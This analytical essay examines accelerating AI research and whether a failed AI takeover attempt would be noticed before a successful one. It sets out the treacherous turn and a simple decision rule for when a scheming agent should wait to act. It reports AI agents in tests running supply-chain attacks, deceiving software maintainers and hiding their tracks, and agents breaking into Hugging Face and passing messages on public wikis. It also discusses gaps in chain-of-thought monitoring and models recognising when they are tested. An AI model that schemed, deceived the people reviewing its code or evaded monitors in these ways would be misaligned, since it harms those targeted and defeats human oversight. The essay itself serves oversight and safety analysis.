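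A tenfold gain of this kind is stranger than having ten times as many employees. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Her figure is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but her calculation is rough and the polls were careless, so the two could easily agree by chance.

The result is also very sensitive to the starting point. With Ord's acceleration of 1.4, x falls to between 1.6 and 1.8, and the gain in labour falls to about threefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a true fourfold gain very unlikely at the time, but said it would radically shorten the author's expected time to advanced AI. The disagreement over the slope of one chart therefore determines whether the estimate describes an impressive tool or something close to a new kind of workforce.

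### A simple model of the feedback loop

A faster pace can last for years without turning into an explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. A small model shows when this happens.

Let S be the quality of the software and R all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

The number r measures how much software improves as total research effort grows. When r is 2, doubling that effort makes the software four times as good. When r is below 1, doubling it makes the software less than twice as good, because ideas are getting harder to find.

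Now suppose AI does all the research, so research goes twice as fast whenever the software becomes twice as good. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but AI does that work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Improvement after 6 months | Improvement after 12 months |
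|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 | 3.2 times | 68 times |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |

With r = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than 14 months. Real software can't become infinitely good, so some limit missing from the model would have to stop the process. With r = 1, the software improves at a steady rate, and with r = 0.7, improvement gradually slows even though AI is doing all the work.

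The three cases are almost the same after six months, though the gap is enormous after 12. An explosion that began on the day of Cotra's post would have made the software only slightly better by the end of February than a loop that was already fading. Her forecast for those six months therefore depends on how fast progress already is, and hardly at all on whether there will be an explosion. Nobody could tell the cases apart by February either, since METR's margin of error after a full year of data is far wider than the gap between 2.7 and 3.2.

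### Full automation and fixed compute

The model assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them. Rodriguez cites the company's estimate that Claude carried out about a quarter of its research from start to finish by August, under human supervision. Any work that people still do limits the overall speedup. If people must do a quarter of every project at human speed, the project can never go more than four times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest.

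The limit becomes less restrictive as AI takes over more of the work. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. AI can speed up research considerably before that point. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for an argument about risk that overlooked this possibility. Six months later, METR reported that such a speed-up had apparently happened.

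The assumption about compute is harder to defend. The model holds the supply fixed but leaves out how this would limit research, even though a thousand AI researchers would need more chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, research speeds up with the square root of S, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. For r = 2 that factor is 1, so the explosion in the first row of the table becomes steady growth at four months per doubling. An explosion then requires r to be greater than 2.

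Two things ease this constraint. Companies keep buying chips, which adds to progress whether or not AI is doing much to speed up its own development. Better software also means many experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and the only way to find out is to train a large model and wait for the run to finish, however clever the researchers are.

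### The dispute over an explosion

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. In Rodriguez's version of the arithmetic, two years of progress took one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, and the steps after that take three months and then six weeks. If the halving continues, all the steps from October 2026 onward add up to 12 months.

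If software used to double every four months, two years of progress is six doublings. In the model, for each set of six to take half as long as the last, r has to be about 1.2 if compute for experiments doesn't matter, and about 3 if it matters as much as labour. Nobody has a reliable value of r for frontier AI research, so 1.2 is hard to rule out. A value of 3 would be remarkable, because it would mean that doubling all the research ever done made the software eight times as good.

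Ege Erdil, a researcher, has long doubted that software alone could cause an explosion in AI progress, and much therefore depends on whether he is right. He regards compute and research labour as complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If they are harder to substitute for each other than Cotra's square root implies, a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful work. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so on this view progress would speed up for a while and then settle at the pace that the chip supply allows.

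METR's study bears on this only indirectly. METR saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would halt progress over the next 12 months. That counts against a version of Erdil's argument in which the shortage should already be visible. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and says it isn't confident in its assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic has also been adding compute, so its experience can't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

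In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued that the loop was still too weak to produce an explosion, as did Tom Cunningham and his co-authors in separate work. In the model, a loop is too weak if each improvement in AI speeds up research too little to offset the added difficulty of the next improvement. Naam based his argument on his figures for agents' slow progress at real work.

The November report weakens the claim that AI's contribution is small. Most of a doubling is a large effect, and the models that revealed it were not public when the sceptics wrote. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the July attack, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong. He had good information and no obvious wish to play down the danger, which suggests that other careful outsiders made the same mistake.

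The sceptics' main point still holds, though. An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, and the published AECI data fit two straight lines with a single bend in October 2025, after which progress is faster but steady. METR reports that AI's contribution has grown over the year, but if other causes were fading at the same time, AI may have replaced them with little effect on the total. Once those causes are gone, further growth in AI's contribution would have to steepen the line. If Anthropic's next few models stay on the present trend, Naam and Cunningham will look right about the loop even though the pace has doubled.

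The report also does little to address Naam's gap between benchmarks and work, because METR measured the kind of task on which he already grants that progress is fast. The gap may matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because much of that research consists of writing code and checking whether a score went up, which suits automatic checks unusually well. AI could therefore speed up AI research long before it could run a hospital or a law firm. But researchers also have to choose which experiments deserve a month of a company's chips, and models were weak at that sort of judgement in METR's own tests.

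Even without an explosion, a doubled pace means the six months to the end of February bring as much progress as a year used to, and people have half as long to respond to each new level of capability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their findings about six weeks after Hugging Face locked out the last agents. METR's study took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model before it ended. With r = 2, the fourth doubling would also take about six weeks, so by the time investigators working at their usual speed published their findings, the latest software would be twice as good as the software they described.

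## Whether a failed attempt would come before a successful one

If AI development has doubled in speed, AI systems will spend less time at each level of ability, including any level at which they might try to seize control and fail. Cotra worries that people would miss a failure like that or that companies would play it down. An older argument is more pessimistic, because it implies that there might be no failure to miss. It combines four claims:

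1. An AI system that wants control and can plan ahead will behave well until it expects to win.
2. Training removes the misbehaviour that people can see and may leave the kind that they can't.
3. Few levels of ability lie between systems too weak to alarm anyone and systems too strong to fail.
4. Fast progress takes AI through those levels quickly.

If some dangerous AI systems act rashly, the chance of a failed takeover attempt before a successful one depends heavily on how long AI is capable enough to attempt a takeover but not to succeed, and on how many agents are running during that period. The length of the period would hardly matter if every dangerous system waited until it could win.

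### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. He illustrates this with a story in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in a sandbox. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they release it, with disastrous results.

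The system's goals need not change at that point. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that an agent may get more of what it wants by cooperating and trading while it is weak, but can take it by force once it is strong. It can then also stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals, so it has less reason to look friendly.

A simple rule illustrates when waiting pays. Let p be an agent's chance of success if it acts now, q its chance if it acts later, and s the chance that it will still be running, with the same goals, when that time comes. If the agent gains nothing from a failed attempt, it should act now only if

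p > s × q

An AI agent with a 5% chance of taking over today and a 60% chance in a year is more likely to succeed if it waits, unless its chance of surviving the year is below one in twelve.

Even an agent that waits until it has a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten, and people would then see a failed attempt before any successful one.

Bostrom warns against reading his idea too narrowly and gives two variants. In one, an AI system expects that if engineers scrap it, they will build a successor with similar goals. It might then malfunction on purpose in some reassuring way, so that the engineers draw a false lesson from the failure and trust the successor more.

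In the other variant, an AI system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. For a long time it gives good answers and earns money, and it has no plan to hide, because it knows no better way to achieve its goal. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

### Reasons to act early

AI companies replace their models every few months, so s in the rule is small. A model with goals of its own may have to act early or not at all, even if it is unlikely to succeed. For example, OpenAI locked away the main model from the July attack within weeks.

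This reply works best for a model whose successors will have different goals. Companies often train the next model with similar methods, so its goals may be similar, and a model that helps build its successor might deliberately pass on its own goals. If an agent cares only that some later system pursues the same goals, s may be close to 1, in which case the agent loses little by waiting.

Copies of a model may also differ in caution because they work on different tasks and see different things. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.1% chance of acting rashly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real copies are not independent, since they share the same weights, but they do vary. Not every agent on the July message board was willing to join the attack.

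Agents can also misjudge their chances. A model that is very good at hacking but bad at predicting people might think it could take over a company, try, and fail. An agent that overestimated human oversight, as the July agents overestimated their scorer, would instead wait longer than it had to, which would give people more time but no warning.

The agents that investigators have caught so far were mostly trying to get a high score or finish a task. Such agents have no long-term plan to hide. They take a forbidden shortcut when they find one, so their offences should become more serious as their abilities grow, and people should see many small ones before a very large one. Incidents in 2026 have roughly followed this pattern, from edited test files to the break-in at Hugging Face.

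Bostrom's electrode example makes this less reassuring. An agent that suddenly discovers a route to control may not have tried it and failed before. But it would still have a history of other shortcuts, and a company that knew that history would have little excuse for concluding that smarter AI is safer.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK institute AISI has produced the best experimental evidence on whether current agents misbehave openly. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 test runs that compared two simulated networks. Agents running on seven models had to break into a network and complete a challenge such as finding protected data. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could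 use the internet.

Agents acted against real people or organisations in one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and in nine, or about a fifth, of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Most of the activity came from a single agent, which left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused that agent's accounts and files.

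That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. It researched the maintainers of a public software project, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

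The agent lied to strangers, but it was not waiting for a better opportunity to act. AISI concluded that it was trying to complete its assigned task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete within the permitted limits, although agents also exceeded those limits when the instructions were sound. The programmer Simon Willison found attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters. He is right that the set-up made trouble likely, but AISI's own staff had not expected anything so serious.

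AISI later checked whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had understood that its target was real. Researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then go ahead. It also made mistakes that favored continuing, describing real targets as simulated but never simulated ones as real.

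*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own analysis. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The 83% applies to one chosen moment in one run, so it isn't the model's attack rate on a fresh task. But these results are hard to reconcile with patient scheming, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity would be unlikely to concede that a plan was harmful and then carry it out in front of its testers.

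In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with the filters off. The model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The newest model behaved worst, whereas in Bostrom's story conduct improves with intelligence until the turn. Part of the increase probably reflects skill, because a model has to be good at deceiving reviewers to complete this kind of attack.

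Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to allow attacks only on listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

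AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of the September results, since a model may behave differently once it detects that it is in a simulation. The results could overstate how readily a model would attack if it acts more freely because it treats the situation as unreal, or understate it if the model behaves well to hide what it would otherwise do.

Tests like these are even less informative about more capable systems. They can expose an agent that misbehaves openly, but a trustworthy agent and one that was waiting to misbehave would both pass. If AISI finds an attack rate near zero in some future model, it won't be able to tell from that number alone which kind of agent it tested. Planting code in a software project is also different from trying to take over. An agent that plants code to finish a task might never attempt a takeover, and one that wanted to take over might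 avoid planting code because it draws attention.

### What training leaves behind

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line. NASA later sent seven spacecraft to land on the moon, and six succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't trace failures this way, because nobody understands the inside of a model well enough. The companies instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

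In an online debate early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one participant predicted that AI employees might embezzle money, AI assistants might threaten their users, and AI soldiers might desert. Companies would gradually eliminate each kind of failure until only patient treachery was left. By then, most people would have seen many failures, so the outcome would depend on whether they generalised from them. The participant put the chance that all AI systems would want a takeover at perhaps 10 to 20%.

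Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 90 bad habits that people can see and 10 that they can't, and that training removes nine in ten of the visible ones. That leaves 9 visible habits and 10 hidden ones. The model behaves much better than before, but people see a tenth as many warnings, and just over half of the remaining bad habits are hidden. This assumes that training doesn't affect the hidden habits. If training instead taught the model a general respect for limits, both kinds would decline.

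The evidence on Astra fits either assumption. OpenAI found that it respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, in evaluations that included a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that count against this finding.

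Both sets of findings can be right, because Astra may overstep less in everyday work but more when a hard hacking task gives it a reason to. This pattern would make sense if training had corrected Astra's behaviour only in the situations that OpenAI looks at most. A less worrying explanation is that AISI's test was likely to bring out bad behaviour, because AISI built it around a situation in which another model had already gone wrong.

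Some misbehaviour is already hard to detect without checking records. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. This is evidence that agents leave cheating unreported, but it falls far short of showing that they are planning to attempt a takeover once they could succeed.

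### The narrow range

Another participant in the same online debate claimed that the range of ability between AI too stupid to do frightening damage and AI too smart to fail at a takeover is very narrow. The participant who had predicted embezzling AI employees asked whether this was true of humans. Many people can kill or frighten others, but almost nobody could take over a country.

The two then found that their disagreement was mostly about how convincing a warning had to be. Perhaps only an attempt to take over the world would persuade half of all sceptics. Smaller events might persuade a tenth of them, and the defender of the narrow range conceded that a series of these was much more likely than a single decisive event.

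Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems may not become more alarming in proportion to their abilities. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. AI systems might do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are still weak enough to be harmless.

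The July attack is a counterexample to the broad version of this claim, because the agents alarmed many people but came nowhere near taking over. Unless the point of no return has already passed unnoticed, AI has been able to frighten people but not to take over for about five months.

A failed takeover attempt requires much more than an alarming incident does. The agents must want control, be able to make a serious attempt, and still be weak enough to lose. No publicly known agent has met the first condition, so we can't infer from the events of 2026 how long AI would be strong enough to make a serious attempt but too weak to succeed.

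Uneven abilities should widen the gap between when AI agents could first attempt a takeover and when they could succeed. Agents could become good enough at hacking to seize an AI company's computers long before they could win over soldiers or run factories. They might then seize the computers but fail at the rest of the takeover. However, an agent that understood its own weaknesses would wait, so these warnings would come mainly from agents with poor judgement.

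In July a careful maintainer was enough to defeat the supply-chain attack on a real project, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Two months later Astra got malicious code past simulated reviewers, but in about 70% of the runs it failed to complete an attack or never tried. If agents attempted such attacks in the real world with a similar success rate, people would probably have the chance to see one fail before one succeeded.

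Other abilities have arrived far more abruptly. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted route for attackers to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI was already testing Sol in July and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster, with a median time of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

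Zero Energy had automatic protections but no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the agents an easier start than AISI had intended, so real companies may be harder targets. The result still matters for the narrow range, because none of these models succeeded only some of the time. If the ability to take over an AI company developed the same way, outsiders might see one model that couldn't do it and then another that reliably could.

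Staff at the developer would see more, since they work with versions the public never gets, such as the main model in the July attack. A failed attempt is therefore most likely to happen inside a company, and outsiders would learn of it only if the company noticed and told them.

### An illustration with waiting times

Whether people see a failure in time also depends on how often agents fail visibly. The numbers below are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that serious, visible incidents happen at random, on average once every four months, and that T months remain before the point of no return. The chance of at least one incident in that time is

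1 − exp(−T/4)

where exp(−T/4) is the chance that none happens. This gives 95% if 12 months remain, 53% for three months and 22% for one.

| If serious visible incidents come on average every | 12 months remain | 3 months remain | 1 month remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (twice as many agents) | 99.8% | 78% | 39% |
| 4 months (the starting assumption) | 95% | 53% | 22% |
| 12 months (agents conceal two incidents in three) | 63% | 22% | 8% |
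| 40 months (counting only attempts to take control, if one incident in ten is such an attempt) | 26% | 7% | 2% |

Nobody knows how often serious incidents happen on average, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as serious. One British think tank counted more than 11 a day this summer. But when Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, it found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe.

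The bottom row covers failed takeover attempts, and it is much less reassuring than the row for incidents in general. Even one in ten is probably too high, because none of this year's known incidents was an attempt to take control. Before a successful takeover, people are therefore far more likely to see another alarming incident than a failed attempt.

Running more agents makes incidents more frequent, as long as each agent is as likely to misbehave as before. This can offset the effect of faster progress. If AI development goes twice as fast, a 12-month period shrinks to six months and the chance of an incident falls from 95% to 78%. If companies also run twice as many agents, the chance goes back up to 95%.

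Better training and better containment both make incidents rarer. All four of Anthropic's incidents, for example, stemmed from one outside partner's faulty test setup. Correcting such faults prevents harm, but it also removes visible incidents without changing what the agents are inclined to do. A winter with few incidents might therefore reflect better sandboxes rather than better-behaved agents.

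The formula treats incidents as independent, but they were not in 2026, when many agents shared a model or a faulty test. If incidents always came in pairs, with one pair every eight months on average, there would still be an average of one incident every four months, but the chance of seeing any within 12 months would fall from 95% to 78%.

Concealment would probably improve gradually, which would reduce the chance of seeing an incident much more over long periods than short ones. If the rate of visible incidents starts at one every four months and halves every three months, the chance of seeing one in the next month is 20%, compared with 22% if the rate stayed constant. Over 12 months, the chance is 64% instead of 95%. With more time, it levels off at about 66%, because incidents become harder to see too quickly for the extra months to add much.

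## Whether anyone would notice in time

In the waiting-time illustration, an incident counts as a warning from the moment it happens. But in 2026 the public often heard about incidents months later, and OpenAI learned of at least one from outsiders.

On 13 May, about two months before the July attack, OpenAI's agents hijacked two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, found the traces in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and other researchers think the agents were testing the network for a way in, though they found no evidence that the agents succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event. Its August report mentions that an agent used an exposed login that day, but only as part of a search for a missing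 biology file.

On 24 May, agents began posting on the German wiki, which had received about ten edits in 20 years. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the wiki's administrator thought the pages were spam and, at the peak, deleted about 100 a day while the agents created about 400. The Nightingale Collective, a group of AI safety researchers, found the pages in late August while searching the public internet for stray agents, and published its findings on 4 September.

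OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks by then, according to a Reuters report quoted in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Reuters' sources also said that some of the company's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation. The Straits Times reports that in the RubyGems case, OpenAI's employees realised their own agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity.

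Researchers then found traces of agents on 12 more websites. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that the new evidence pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the group's first report.

### From event to disclosure

Each delay in the table starts on the day the activity began. Some OpenAI staff spoke about the May activity at a security conference before the company's full report of 26 August, so two of the delays are upper limits.

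| What OpenAI's agents did | Began | OpenAI knew | The public knew | Delay to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked RubyGems | May | After outsiders found it | About 11 September | About 4 months |
| Probed Hugging Face | 13 May | In part by 26 August | In part on 26 August, the rest in September | 105 days for the first part, about 4 months for the rest |
| Posted on the German wiki | 24 May | Some weeks before 4 September | 4 September | 103 days |
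| Reached the internet through OpenAI's software store | 26 May | At about the same time | By 26 August | Up to 92 days |
| Took administrator control of that store | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, takeover discovered on 5 July | By 26 August | Up to 61 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days, then 10 |
| Got past an internet filter in training | 20 September | In time to stop the run | Within days | Days |
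| Wrote scripts to copy email | A few weeks before 18 November | By 18 November | 18 November | A few weeks |

The table leaves out the undated attack on an Australian government healthcare site, because its delay is unknown.

The public learned of the July break-in quickly because the victim had a security team and published its findings. The incidents that stayed private longest either harmed nobody who could identify the agents or took place inside OpenAI. The two autumn cases became public faster, but that is a small sample, and the table leaves out any undisclosed autumn incidents.

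A delay of 103 days is more than half of Cotra's six months. If time horizons double every four months, the best agents could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the time the public heard about the wiki.

Reporting delays matter most for a new kind of incident. Suppose agents become able to attempt a takeover six months before the point of no return, and visible attempts then happen on average once every four months. People would have a 78% chance of learning of an attempt in time if they heard at once, 76% if they heard after ten days, and 53% if they heard after three months. With a steady delay, people would still receive as many reports of familiar kinds of incident, but each report would describe older and weaker agents than the ones then running.

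### What OpenAI saw before July

Around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff on call traced the scanning to agents in a hacking test and found that they were using the software store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue.

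The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it and created an unauthorised account. They took the store offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and put a rebuilt version online. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents had built a message board or why their communication mattered.

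In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar complains that OpenAI let its tests continue after each of these signals. That is slightly unfair about July, when the company interrupted them for about two days, but it dealt only with the agents' tools and did not explain their behaviour.

The alerts reached staff, who saw a scan, a strange account and an outage. A security team knows how to fix each of these separately, but the staff apparently did not ask what a group of agents that had done all three might do next. More alerts of the same kind would not have helped much unless somebody had the job of connecting them.

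OpenAI also had evidence that it hadn't read. Before July, it mainly monitored the reasoning of the coding agents its staff used, and gave less attention to research runs. It later reviewed records from one training run that helped produce the main July model, and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

Even the discovery of the July attack depended partly on luck. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, the separate break-in at OpenAI set off an alert. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's systems too, the company might have taken longer to link them to the attack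 on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have made the link itself.

### What each kind of detection would miss

Activity logs record what agents do to computers and networks. They are good at catching scans, new accounts and unusual traffic, even when an agent lies about its plans. But they are poor at showing when an ordinary action has a forbidden purpose. In May, for example, agents wrote their first messages to each other using logins that OpenAI had given them. Logs also help only if someone reads them in time. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asks how OpenAI missed nearly 20,000 messages on public websites over several weeks.

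An agent's chain of thought can reveal what it is trying to do. OpenAI claims that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the July agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and had reopened their message board about 60 hours before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI made the claim after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Monitors may do worse on misconduct that nobody has seen before, and they would miss plans that an agent doesn't write down.

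False alarms are another difficulty. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless agent in 1,000, a test with 30,000 agents would produce about 30 false alarms. Staff who had to stop the test each time would soon want a less sensitive monitor.

Tests can expose bad behaviour before a model is released. But the July attack began during a test, and the main model involved was never meant for release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety company Apollo Research, argues in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that outsiders should therefore assess models that companies use internally. Otherwise a company could test every product carefully and still lose control of a research prototype.

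Outside investigators have less reason than a company to play down an incident, but they see only what the company shows them or what agents leave in public. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May signals. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The Nightingale Collective did not need permission to investigate, but it had no access to OpenAI's internal information.

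Victims notice when something happens to their own systems, but they may not recognise it as a warning about AI. Epoch AI spotted the Gemini agents while they were still active. The wiki's administrator was deleting pages three months before the public knew that agents had written them, but he had no way of knowing that the spam came from an AI company's training runs.

In Cotra's scenario of a rogue deployment, outsiders could give much less help with detection. If agents hid on an AI company's own computers and attacked only that company, they would leave no traces on public websites, and no other victim could report them. Detection would depend on the company's logs, its monitors and any investigators it had let in.

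### Signs that detection is getting harder

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. This was only one run, and the figures include only the awareness that researchers could detect.

A model that recognises tests can seem safer than it is. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will see it misbehave about 4% of the time, so they will underestimate the problem but still notice it. If it recognises 90% of tests, they will see it misbehave only 0.5% of the time and might decide it is safe. Testers would underestimate serious misconduct even more if tests for it were especially easy for models to recognise.

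Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5, for example, attacked at least as often after AISI told it that its target was real. A future model that recognises tests reliably and has a reason to pass them would be more dangerous.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. This doesn't imply that Astra is hiding anything, but it is troubling because OpenAI's claim that it would catch another attack like the one in July relies most on reading the chain of thought. If new models' reasoning becomes less informative, OpenAI could monitor every run and still learn less from each one. OpenAI's statement is also better evidence for Cotra's worry than the July attack was, because the July agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing.

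### What was in place by December

By the end of August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, with round-the-clock alerts for the most severe cases. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. Staff who receive an urgent alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

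An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. The rule also addresses the mistake of 27 June by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. But it works only if staff follow it, perhaps during an expensive training run they do not want to interrupt.

Other parts were unfinished when OpenAI described them. The company aimed to monitor every run that gives a model tools, and it was still building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert. OpenAI halted the training run of 20 September, which suggests that at least part of the new arrangement works but does not show how much the monitors miss.

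Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a time. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a large improvement on the six days at OpenAI, and CBS News reported in September that Anthropic was also bringing METR in to help it understand its own incidents. But METR's staff spent the 11 weeks measuring the pace of AI development rather than watching for hidden agents, and they finished at the end of October. Because their stays are temporary, embedded evaluators may learn a great deal about a company and still be absent when something goes wrong.

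The rules on disclosure had improved less. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it did not announce the wiki activity as a security incident because it had historically treated misbehaviour by its models as a research question to write up in technical publications. In September it admitted that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, which helps to explain why a company could see a warning for months without thinking of it as news. It promised a framework within weeks.

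US law did not require OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe, Fortune (2026) reports. The European Commission confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. These deadlines only cover reports to officials, so the public could still wait much longer. They also apply only to models on the market, which probably leaves out the main model in the July attack, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

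Five months before the attack, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, had proposed a way to track such signs. Its framework borrows "indications and warning" from national security, where analysts agree in advance which observations would suggest that a threat is growing. The framework has five levels of severity. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explains that at level 3 several serious signals may coincide, but people can still intervene and reverse the situation. At level 4 people may start to lose that ability, and the signs can include active concealment, real harm and a system working against its own safeguards.

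The July attack shows both the value of this scheme and a weakness in it. The agents faked records, damaged a real company's security and worked around OpenAI's controls, all of which resemble level 4. But people shut them down, so the attack belongs at level 3 when judged by reversibility. Officials who judged it by the agents' behavior would have reacted more strongly than officials who asked whether they could still stop the agents.

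Classifying an incident by its signs seems safer than classifying it by reversibility, which is hard to judge while the incident is under way. Agreed levels would also have helped staff see the scan they found in June and the strange administrator account they found in July as steps in the same direction. But nobody outside the company can classify an incident it hasn't reported, and a government applying IST's levels from the outside would have missed most of the signs in May and June.

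### Christiano's doubt

Paul Christiano told Patel in November that risk assessment and governance were "probably not mature enough to notice" when things start to go off the rails and to respond appropriately. People might then recognise the danger only once it was too late. Christiano serves on the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages these risks, so he has taken on part of the job of fixing this problem.

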